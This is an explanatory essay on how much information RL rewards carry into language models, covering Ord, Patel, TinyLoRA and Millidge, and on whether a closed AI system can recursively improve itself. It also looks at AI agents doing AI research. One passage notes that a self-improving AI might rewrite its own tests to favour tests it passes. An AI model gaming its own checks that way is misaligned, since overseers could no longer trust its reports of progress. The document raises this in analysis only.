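Sutton's field, reinforcement learning (RL), trains a system by letting it try things and rewarding what works. AI companies now apply it to language models after pretraining. Typically, the model receives a maths problem, writes thousands of tokens of reasoning and gives an answer. A program compares the answer with the correct one and returns a pass or a fail. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. An episode is one attempt, from the problem to the reward.

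Carmack and Byrnes used small numbers to argue that AI would be easier to build than people thought. Others have drawn a pessimistic conclusion from the small amount of information in a reward. If a model generates thousands of tokens and receives at most one bit of feedback, RL looks like a very slow way to learn.

### What a label and a reward can carry

If a model gives probability p to the right answer, showing it that answer provides −log₂ p bits. A DNA compressor needs the same number of bits to store a letter it gave probability p.

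A trainer who only marks the model's own answer provides much less. A pass has probability p and carries −log p bits. A fail has probability 1 − p and carries −log(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average for one reward:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is never more than one bit, and it reaches one bit only when passes and fails are equally likely.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
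|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 99/100 | 0.0145 | 0.081 |

In the top row, a pass provides the full 16.6 bits, but the model needs 100,000 attempts on average to get one. Together, those attempts provide about 18 bits, barely more than the model would get from seeing the right answer once.

These figures describe what reaches the model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, worked out how much of it can get into the weights. His derivation, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), covers policy gradients, the family of RL methods that companies mostly use on language models. Each update G is a direction multiplied by a number A. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely, and it depends only on what the model wrote.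 The number, called the advantage, measures how much better the attempt did than expected. Anything the update reveals about the unknown reward rule R must therefore come through A:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log B

The left side is the information the update carries about the rule, given everything earlier in training, and B is the number of values A can take. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model can't get more information from a reward.

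The bound also limits the conditional complexity of the trained weights. Someone who had the base model, the problems, the training code and the random seed could reproduce a run from its list of rewards. After n pass/fail episodes, specifying the weights therefore takes at most about n more bits.

Schulman warns that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. A system that also learned to predict its observations, such as the error message a program will produce, could get far more information from the same episode.

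### Ord's comparison with pretraining

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the best-known version of the pessimistic argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes in the two kinds of training.

In pretraining, every token is a labelled answer. A token can give an untrained model at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 bits later in pretraining, when the model can use the preceding text to predict the next token.

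Ord checks this last figure against GPT-4. He assumes that it has 10¹² parameters of about 30 bits each and that it trained on 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token, in agreement with the figure. But a parameter can memorise only about 3.6 bits, which lowers the storage to 0.36 bits per token. Schulman estimates that a typical token carries about one bit. Ord's conclusion would still hold even with a tenfold error here, because his figures for RL are so much lower.

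DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens to solve a problem from the AIME, an American maths competition, and a later version used 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a rough minimum for one episode, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Long programming tasks yield even less information per token. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million tokens for each of its tasks, including the text the model read, and Ord guesses that such a task takes a million tokens of output. Training on it with a single pass or fail would yield less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that RL has reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

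Ord predicted that RL's gains would be deep but narrow. He did not conclude that it would fail, since by October 2025 it had already produced models that did very well at competition maths and programming. He cited DeepMind's game-playing systems as precedents. The company's Go program beat every human but couldn't have played noughts and crosses, and training its Atari system on one game usually made it worse at learning another. In contrast, a pretrained model that learned to predict text about everything from particle physics to Harry Potter picked up skills its makers hadn't planned, some of which were discovered only when the public tried it. Ord expected fewer such surprises as companies relied more on RL. He also expected progress on targeted benchmarks to mean less than it once had.

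Ord cautioned that the count only limits what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less than the limit in either kind of training. Trainers might also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubted that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether you solved a problem is nearly always relevant to solving it, while many of the bits in pretraining describe things like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

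A low rate of bits per token also doesn't imply that progress will slow down. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same gain, it would start far behind but could improve just as steadily with each doubling of computation. Progress would slow only if that ratio grew during training, which can happen when episodes get longer. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If episodes lengthen in proportion to the number already completed, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of episodes, so a hundred times the computation yields only ten times as many rewards.

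Ord argued separately that RL scales badly, and that a model needs about 10,000 times more RL training to gain as much as it does from 100 times more computation when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on RL scaling.

### Patel on low pass rates

Ord's figures assume close to one bit per episode, which requires a pass rate near one half. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, pointed out that a model learning a difficult skill starts with a much lower one. The information per unit of computation is the number of episodes per unit of computation multiplied by the bits per episode. Ord had concentrated on the first factor, and Patel argued that the second is also tiny for most of training.

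He imagines teaching an untrained model to complete "The sky is" by reward alone, whereas pretraining would show it the word "blue". The model would guess random words and learn from each failure only that the word was wrong. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the first success would take about 100,000 guesses, and an answer two tokens long would take about ten billion.

Patel then assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. If so, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as long as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and training spends most of its time at pass rates where a reward carries almost no information. The information in a reward is comparable to that in a label only during a short final part of training.

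Common training methods make this worse. They have the model attempt each problem several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from the group. With a pass rate of 1 in 100 and 32 attempts per problem, about 72% of groups contain no success. With a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, it would take about 3,100 groups, on average, to get one that contains a success.

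The arithmetic is right, and it explains several of the ways companies train models. They pretrain first because pretraining raises the pass rate enough for rewards to be informative. They often give a model harder problems as it improves. In games, a system can play against a copy of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near one half.

The assumption about equal effort is less secure. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* reports on a discussion among AI researchers that Patel hosted in September 2026. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said there that the pass rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% in something like a phase change. If such jumps are common, a model passes through much of the information-poor range quickly. But a pass rate of 0.5% is still hundreds of times higher than Patel's starting point, so such a jump doesn't help a model that almost never succeeds.

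### Small adapters that match full training

If RL puts only a small amount of information into a model, a small change to the weights should be able to hold it. Schulman and Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the model's weights and adds a small trainable part, called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor, and A and B are two thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, while its rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

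Thinking Machines trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, both with adapters of different ranks and by training every weight. They tried a range of learning rates for each setting. The rank-1 adapter reached the same best score as full training, to within noise. They repeated the comparison with a Qwen model on a larger and harder set, where the learning curves were almost identical. The models with adapters also developed the same behaviours as the fully trained ones, such as checking their work and backtracking when a line of reasoning failed.

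This result was predictable from the bound. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter has three million parameters. Thinking Machines made the same calculation for R1-Zero, which trained on 5.3 million episodes. The rewards come to at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 700 kilobytes, so Thinking Machines predicted that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results too.

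Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token, gave a different result. On large sets of examples, models with small adapters at first learned as fast as models with all their weights trained, then fell behind, and smaller adapters fell behind sooner. So an adapter's size can limit learning when each token provides information. This contrast supports the claim that rewards provide much less information, although an RL run might need only a small change to the model for another reason, perhaps because the model could already nearly do the task.

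### A gain from 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, begins by factoring each frozen weight matrix to find the two directions in which it acts most strongly. The update can only act within those directions:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from factoring the original matrix, and P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many weight matrices can share them, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

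They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. With 13 trained parameters, stored in 26 bytes, RL raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The size of the gain depends on where the model started. In other results from the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and 76% is the score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The higher baseline comes from another research group, so differences in prompts or scoring may explain it. If 88.2% is the right starting point, 13 parameters gained less than four points on this test. The harder tests in that set of results leave more room for improvement:

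| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Here training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87% of it. This is better evidence than the jump from 76% to 91%, which depends on one disputed baseline on one easy test.

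The bound holds in these experiments. For GSM8K, Morris and colleagues used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, and went through the set three times. That gives 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The true limit is lower because the model usually passed. At a pass rate of 76% a reward carries at most 0.80 bits, and at 91% at most 0.44, so the total is probably between 40,000 and 70,000 bits. The trained update is far smaller, at 208 bits. Those 208 bits completely specify the improved model, given the original model and the fixed random matrices.

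The 90,000-bit update made a large difference to a 15-gigabyte model, though someone who knew only the bound might have expected little. It had this effect because, like the 22 bytes of change in HARE5, it patched a system that already worked. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mostly changes its style, for instance by getting it to write longer solutions.

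The differences between models fit this explanation. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case a small update had more existing ability to bring out. Larger models also needed smaller updates. All these tests were in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for science or creative writing.

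There are about 4 × 10⁶² possible 208-bit updates, but RL found a good one after 90,000 attempts at the problems because each reward indicated which way to adjust the 13 numbers. Training even one parameter raised the model's score by about four points, and in that case there are at most 65,536 possible updates, few enough to test them all.

### Millidge's explanation

By 2026 the question had become why RL worked so well, rather than whether it could teach a model much. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, had found arguments like Ord's convincing and was puzzled by how fast RL worked in practice. Models often improved noticeably after as few as ten training steps, which almost never happens in pretraining.

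His explanation, from July 2026, is that the two kinds of training provide bits about different things. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a solution is right. The text contains bits that would help with a given task, but they are far outnumbered by bits that would not. A reward carries only one bit, but that bit is about what the trainer wants.

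Morris and colleagues give a similar account of why supervised fine-tuning needs larger updates. Nothing in a worked example marks which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the writer's phrasing along with the method. RL samples many attempts at each problem. Features that lead to success consistently coincide with high rewards, while irrelevant ones appear in good and bad attempts alike, so their effects cancel out.

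Morris and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with supervised training. Their supervised runs used answers that the model hadn't written, and imitating an unfamiliar style may be harder than learning the same method in its own. Millidge makes a comparison that avoids this problem. He says that training a model on its own successful solutions also works less well than RL, even though every token then contributes to the training. He gives no measurements, and the result is less surprising than he suggests. The only new information about the task that the model gets from its own solution is that the solution passed. Training on such solutions therefore also provides no more than one bit per attempt, and it makes no use of the failed attempts.

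Millidge also exaggerates when he describes the single bit as all signal. A model that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess, or through two errors that cancel, still passes, and a fail doesn't show which of 10,000 tokens went wrong. He does acknowledge that the signal can vary a lot between attempts, which is why trainers need many of them.

The rest of his account explains the experiments well, but a few precise bits are enough only when the base model is already close to what the trainer wants. They can't teach a model a language from scratch, because rewards provide far less information than a language requires. Older RL systems, which had to learn everything from rewards, needed enormous amounts of play to master Atari games that people pick up in minutes. Millidge thinks this is why companies have put so much effort into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL in which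 the model learns to predict worked reasoning and other text that resembles the desired behaviour. In the discussion that 张 reports, he estimated that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to where it ends up after RL. O'Neill added that RL changes the weights very little, which protects a model's general abilities but limits how much new knowledge it can add.

Ord and Millidge agree on the number of bits RL delivers and on the need for a strong base model. Their accounts differ mainly in what they imply more RL would achieve, and there was some evidence about that by late 2026.

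### Depth and breadth by late 2026

Companies have used RL heavily despite its low rate of bits. Lambert (2026) writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that RL now uses more computation than pretraining on balance. In his example, Reflection AI pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips of the same kind for four weeks, with more than 100 million episodes. If each episode ended in a pass or a fail, 100 million of them provided at most 12.5 megabytes. Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens at one bit each would provide 2.5 terabytes, or 200,000 times as much. Reflection AI still used about 70% more chip time for RL than for pretraining, so it evidently didn't value the two by the number of bits they provided.

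METR's measurements are the clearest evidence on depth. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. When Ord wrote, he cited a doubling time of seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. METR measured the later figure on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

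This result fits Ord's prediction of deep gains in the subjects that companies chose for RL. It counts against inferring from his figures that progress would soon slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, noted the same tenfold pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of spending on computation. By Lambert's account, RL now takes up more than half of that spending, but METR's November figures showed no slowdown. The predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

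The growth is also hard to explain if models get only one bit from each full-length task. If companies had trained models on tasks as long as the models' time horizons, with a single reward at the end, each doubling of the horizon would have halved the information per token. Companies could avoid this by training on shorter tasks if the skills carry over to longer ones, as Cotra had thought possible. In Patel's discussion, O'Neill called this "horizon generalization" and counted it among the reasons for steady progress.

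The evidence on how broadly models have improved is mixed. METR's newest tests include some that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that the tasks behind this finding are easy to check and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

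By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge said that RL already generalises in practice. Schulman agreed that progress could continue but thought weak judgment was still holding models back. He also said that models trained with RL lose variety in creative writing, returning to the same themes and even the same characters' names.

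This is roughly the pattern Ord predicted, with the largest gains where companies can check the answers. But it is weak evidence for his explanation. Companies give rewards mostly in mathematics and programming because a program can mark the results. Models would improve most in those subjects even if each reward carried a thousand bits. Separating the two explanations would require training models on the same problems with rewards of different richness, such as pass or fail versus detailed partial credit, and comparing their performance on unrelated tasks.

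Companies have meanwhile found ways to make RL training broader. Lambert estimates that about a million separate training environments are currently in use, each with its own tasks and way of checking them. He also describes a method used for several recent models, in which developers use RL to train a specialist model for each subject and then train one final model to imitate all of them. The specialists may be as narrow as Ord expected, but the final model learns from them token by token, so it receives far more than one bit per attempt.

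## The claim that a closed system cannot improve itself

Rewards give a model a little information from outside. An AI that rewrote its own code in isolation would get none, and some people conclude that it could never become much more capable than it was at the start. If they are right, their conclusion rebuts the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

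### Two theorems about processing

The data processing inequality is a theorem of Shannon's information theory. It concerns a source X, a signal Y that depends on X, and a result Z that someone computes from Y alone:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves four equally likely readings of a number plate. Software can sharpen the picture until one reading looks crisp, but that reading still has a three in four chance of being wrong.

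The algorithmic version is the inequality used for the adult brain, applied to a program f that turns x into f(x):

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant

Now take a program p₁ whose output is a new program p₂, whose output is p₃, and so on, with no input along the way. Applying the inequality at every step allows a few extra bits each time, so n rewrites might seem to add bits in proportion to n. But there is a shorter description of the result. One program can contain p₁, the number n, and a loop that keeps running the latest program and replacing it with its output:

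K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₁) + K(n) + a constant

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) mentions a code for writing n in at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. A billion rewrites therefore add at most about 41 bits, plus the length of the loop, which is the same for every n.

People sometimes overstate this result. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), the data compression programmer Matt Mahoney listed arguments for and against self-improvement. One argument against it was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". In an exchange quoted by McCabe (2008), Peter de Blanc refuted this claim with a machine that repeatedly copies itself, adding one to the model number in its memory each time. All the copies differ, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some copy must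 be more complex than the original, and the first such copy was made by a machine less complex than itself. The gain is only the few bits needed for the number, as the bound allows, and the new machine is no better at anything.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

Mahoney turned the question into a formal model, which he drafted in 2008 and returned to in 2010. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, describes it roughly as follows:

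1. A goal is a function that gives every output a score.
2. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising, and never falls, as it runs for longer.
3. One program improves on another if it does better at the same goal in the same time.
4. A program improves itself recursively if it can output a better program, which can output a better one, and so on without end.

The nth program's complexity can exceed the first one's by only about log n bits, according to the argument about the loop. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes this to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

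Mahoney himself was more optimistic, writing in *The Future of AI* (2025) that he had shown that "even very simple programs can recursively self improve". Both readings fit the model, because it puts no limit on the score. Suppose the score is the number of correct digits of π that a program has stored, and each version adds one more digit. The score rises forever, while K grows by only about log n bits.

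The model also depends on the strong assumption that self-improvement uses no information that was unavailable at the start. Mahoney explained that this was what he meant by the term in a message that Denis (2008) quotes in full. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education, evolution, and the development of language and culture. He also accepted that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary one that gives better answers when left running. His bound is correct, but it doesn't cover machine learning, which AI companies use to improve their models.

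### Training a model on its own output

A recent version of the argument deals with language models directly. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a model cannot improve itself just by training successors on its own text. If Q is the old model's distribution over texts and R is the new one's, then

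expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is, and the new model can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models and is zero only when they are identical. So by this measure, the best successor is an exact copy. Any improvement has to come from some other goal or source of data.

Zenil and colleagues don't rest this argument on the data processing inequality, which they regard as a limit on every method and so no guide to which methods work. They also say they aren't claiming to prove that self-improvement is impossible in general. They exempt systems that build and test programs, equations or other explicit models, including neural networks that do this, and they say Fable and Astra are moving towards such methods. We can therefore infer little about the leading models of 2026 from the subtitle's warning that self-improvement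 is "not near" without these methods.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every program consistent with the data and favours short ones. They had 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters predict digits produced by small programs, and compared them with a baseline that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that gave this baseline a 10% weight could never trail it by more than 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model trailed it by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5. This is evidence against calling these models Solomonoff predictors, but a model can predict such digits badly and still write useful software.

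Repeated self-training can cause model collapse, the damage that builds up when each generation of models learns from the last one's output. Sampling is part of the cause. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand items and the next generation learns only from a thousand samples, there is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears, and then no later generation can recover it. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random items differ. In their simplified model, each generation trained on N samples loses on average 1/N of that diversity. With a thousand samples, half is gone after about 700 generations.

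Fresh data can prevent this, and its share needn't stay large. Suppose each generation mixes some real data into the old model's distribution, and ignore sampling noise. If the real share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the original error shrinks toward zero. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains, because the corrections shrink too quickly. The work on real training that Zenil and colleagues review fits this general picture. Replacing the old data with synthetic data can cause collapse, while keeping the old data, or correcting and editing the synthetic data, can prevent it.

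### New abilities without new bits

Without mentioning bits, Yampolskiy gives the argument that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. This would be plausible if time didn't matter, since the first agent could simulate the second. But as a comment on the post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out, the second agent may run much faster than the first agent's simulation of it.

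A compiler, which turns source code into machine code, can get faster by processing its own source. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) supposes that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with later passes soon adding nothing. The compiler speeds up without receiving any information, then stalls because it has a fixed set of optimizations. The information bound doesn't imply that a system with better ones would stall at the same point. Copying also adds ability but almost no complexity. In McCabe's example, a billion PCs have a K not much larger than one PC's but can do far more work.

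AlphaZero is the clearest case of a closed system improving itself. DeepMind gave the program the rules of a game and had it play against itself, adjusting its neural network according to who won. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it used no human games, and that both the rules and the learning method are simple to describe. Yet it became superhuman at chess, and its weights take up megabytes. The bound on GPT-2's weights had to include gigabytes of text, but AlphaZero needed none. If its training can be repeated exactly, the K of its weights is no larger than the combined size of the code, the rules and a random seed.

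AlphaZero doesn't violate either theorem. The rules of chess determine the best move in any position, so in Shannon's sense there is no uncertainty about it. AlphaZero needed computation to find it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list that contains a single 1, where the learner has time to check only some of the entries. The list fully determines where the 1 is, but with 1,024 entries and time to check half of them, the learner gains on average 5.5 of the 10 bits needed to locate it. With more time, the learner gains more bits from the same list.

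### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for observers with limited computing time. Let X be a dataset and T a time limit. Consider every program P that can, within that limit, generate such data and calculate the probability of any given dataset. Then choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions, as a DNA compressor does. For the best program, the first term is called the **epiplexity** of the data, and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity is how much structure the observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks like noise.

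Pseudorandom generators show why the time limit matters. They turn a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin flips. With unlimited time, an observer finds only the information in the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer, the time-bounded entropy of the string is almost its full length. So for that observer, a fixed computation has created information. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

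But the information created here is noise, and the string's epiplexity stays close to a small constant. Their theorem about structure is much weaker, showing only that epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size for some kinds of data. The claim that computation can create something worth learning therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how much structure each had learned. The quick method adds up how much worse the network's predictions were during training than at the end. A more rigorous method has one network learn from another and counts the bits needed to describe that training. The quick estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

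One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step a rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes eight bits. Finzi and colleagues applied each of three rules 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row:

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
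|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Continued as computation increased | Medium | High |

The three programs are equally short and take the same work to run, but only rule 54 produced data that a model can learn a lot from. Its patterns include small shapes that travel and collide, and a model can use these to predict the outcome without following every step. When Finzi and colleagues let a model work through the intermediate steps, it did worse until it had enough computation, then apparently learned the short rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. This suggests that the extra structure was a set of shortcuts for an observer that lacked the computation to run the rule. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess may be similar, since a player with unlimited time could search every game to the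 end and wouldn't need strategy.

Predicting data can also require abilities that the process behind the data never used. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to work out who it is from the clues. To test this, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from tables of probabilities and hid part of each table from the model. The model learned to use the visible probabilities and to infer the missing ones from the sequence, which the generating program never did. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

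This doesn't contradict Zenil's equation. A successor with the same design and resources can copy the old model. But when the data come from a process that is easy to run and hard to reverse, a model that imitates it well may have to learn more than the process contains. Finzi and colleagues therefore suggest making synthetic data with transformations that are hard to reverse.

The order of the data can matter too. In one experiment with chess games, some models were trained on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the model has to infer how the game reached that position. It gave higher epiplexity, and after further training, the models that had learned from it were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but equally good at chess puzzles.

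In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a model can learn from data. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random detail. This is another reason to distrust LeCun's comparison in bytes of a child's data with a language model's. Even the structure that epiplexity measures may be useless for a particular task.

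### Two meanings of "closed"

Mahoney calls a system closed if it gets no information from outside. Zenil and colleagues call a training loop closed if the same model supplies the examples and targets and judges the results. AlphaZero is closed in Mahoney's sense but not in theirs, because the rules of chess determine who won, regardless of what its network predicts.

A proof checker does the same job in mathematics. It can reject an invalid step however confident the model is, as Lean could while Claude was working on the Riemann hypothesis. Its verdicts keep the model from building on its own mistakes, even though the checker provides no facts about the outside world and every proof it accepts follows from a short list of axioms. Tests of speed and correctness serve the same purpose when a model generates many candidate programs, so training on the ones that pass can help even if the model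 wrote all of them.

Experiments and users provide information that the system could not compute from what it already has. A chemist's measurement can rule out a theory that fits all the earlier data, and a user can report that the program solved the wrong problem. Each pass-or-fail result may carry no more than one bit, but a widely used system can collect a great many results.

Zenil and colleagues see the main difficulty in tasks where the standard of success has to improve along with the system. Chess has a fixed definition of winning, but a scientist studying something unfamiliar has to decide what to measure. An AI that rewrote its own tests might come to prefer tests it passes. This is a serious problem for broad self-improvement, but it concerns the quality of the system's judgment, so it would remain even if the system received terabytes of new data every day.

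### Legg's limit on predictors

The number of bits does limit one kind of ability. Shane Legg studied programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof turns a predictor against itself:

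1. Take any predictor p and run it to get its first guess. Write down the opposite symbol.
2. Show p what has been written so far, and again write the opposite of its guess. Continue forever.
3. The program that writes this sequence needs only p and a short loop, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p.
4. Since p gets every symbol wrong, the sequence can't be among those it learns. If p learns everything up to complexity n, the sequence must be more complex than n, and so p must have a complexity of at least about n.

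Together with the bound on rewriting, this limits how far a closed system can improve itself. For example, a one-megabyte program that rewrites itself a billion times without input cannot become a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to two megabytes.

Legg's other results show how little this limits practical systems. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. One fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose first n symbols can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, since by the 300th symbol 2ⁿ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

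That short predictor is also far too slow to use, because it tries all programs up to a growing length. Legg notes that his theorem still holds when the measure of complexity includes running time, so every fast predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as easy to compute as the predictor itself. But that sequence is built to defeat the predictor, and we have no reason to expect the weather or a company's accounts to behave that way.

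### AI systems doing AI research

The systems that now work on AI research are not closed in either sense. They learned from human text, they run experiments, and people check their results, so only tests can show how much they can contribute.

AI systems do well when a computer can measure success. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that improved a piece of GPU code used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The experts who had set the task found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The post contrasts this with deeper contributions by people, such as Muon, a new way of updating a network's weights that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21% in a public speed contest.

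Open-ended questions have been harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the work and found no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approaches. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that even if agents overcome these weaknesses, a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world experiments could slow progress.

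OpenAI has measured how its own researchers use agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. In June 2026 the agents' total effort was still below the human staff's. These figures don't measure how much of the agents' work was useful.

A single figure for effort also doesn't show which research tasks agents can do. Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" divides the research work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments rather than test results, but repeating them over time could show whether agents are taking over the hard parts of research or only doing more of the easy ones. This matters because tasks that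 are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up a larger share of researchers' work, as Help Net Security notes.

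## How many bits human values take

If AI systems take over more of the research, their goals matter more. Some researchers have used description length to argue that human values are too complicated to give to a machine, while others have used it to argue that a short message is enough for a trained model to find them.

### Yudkowsky's claim that values have no short specification

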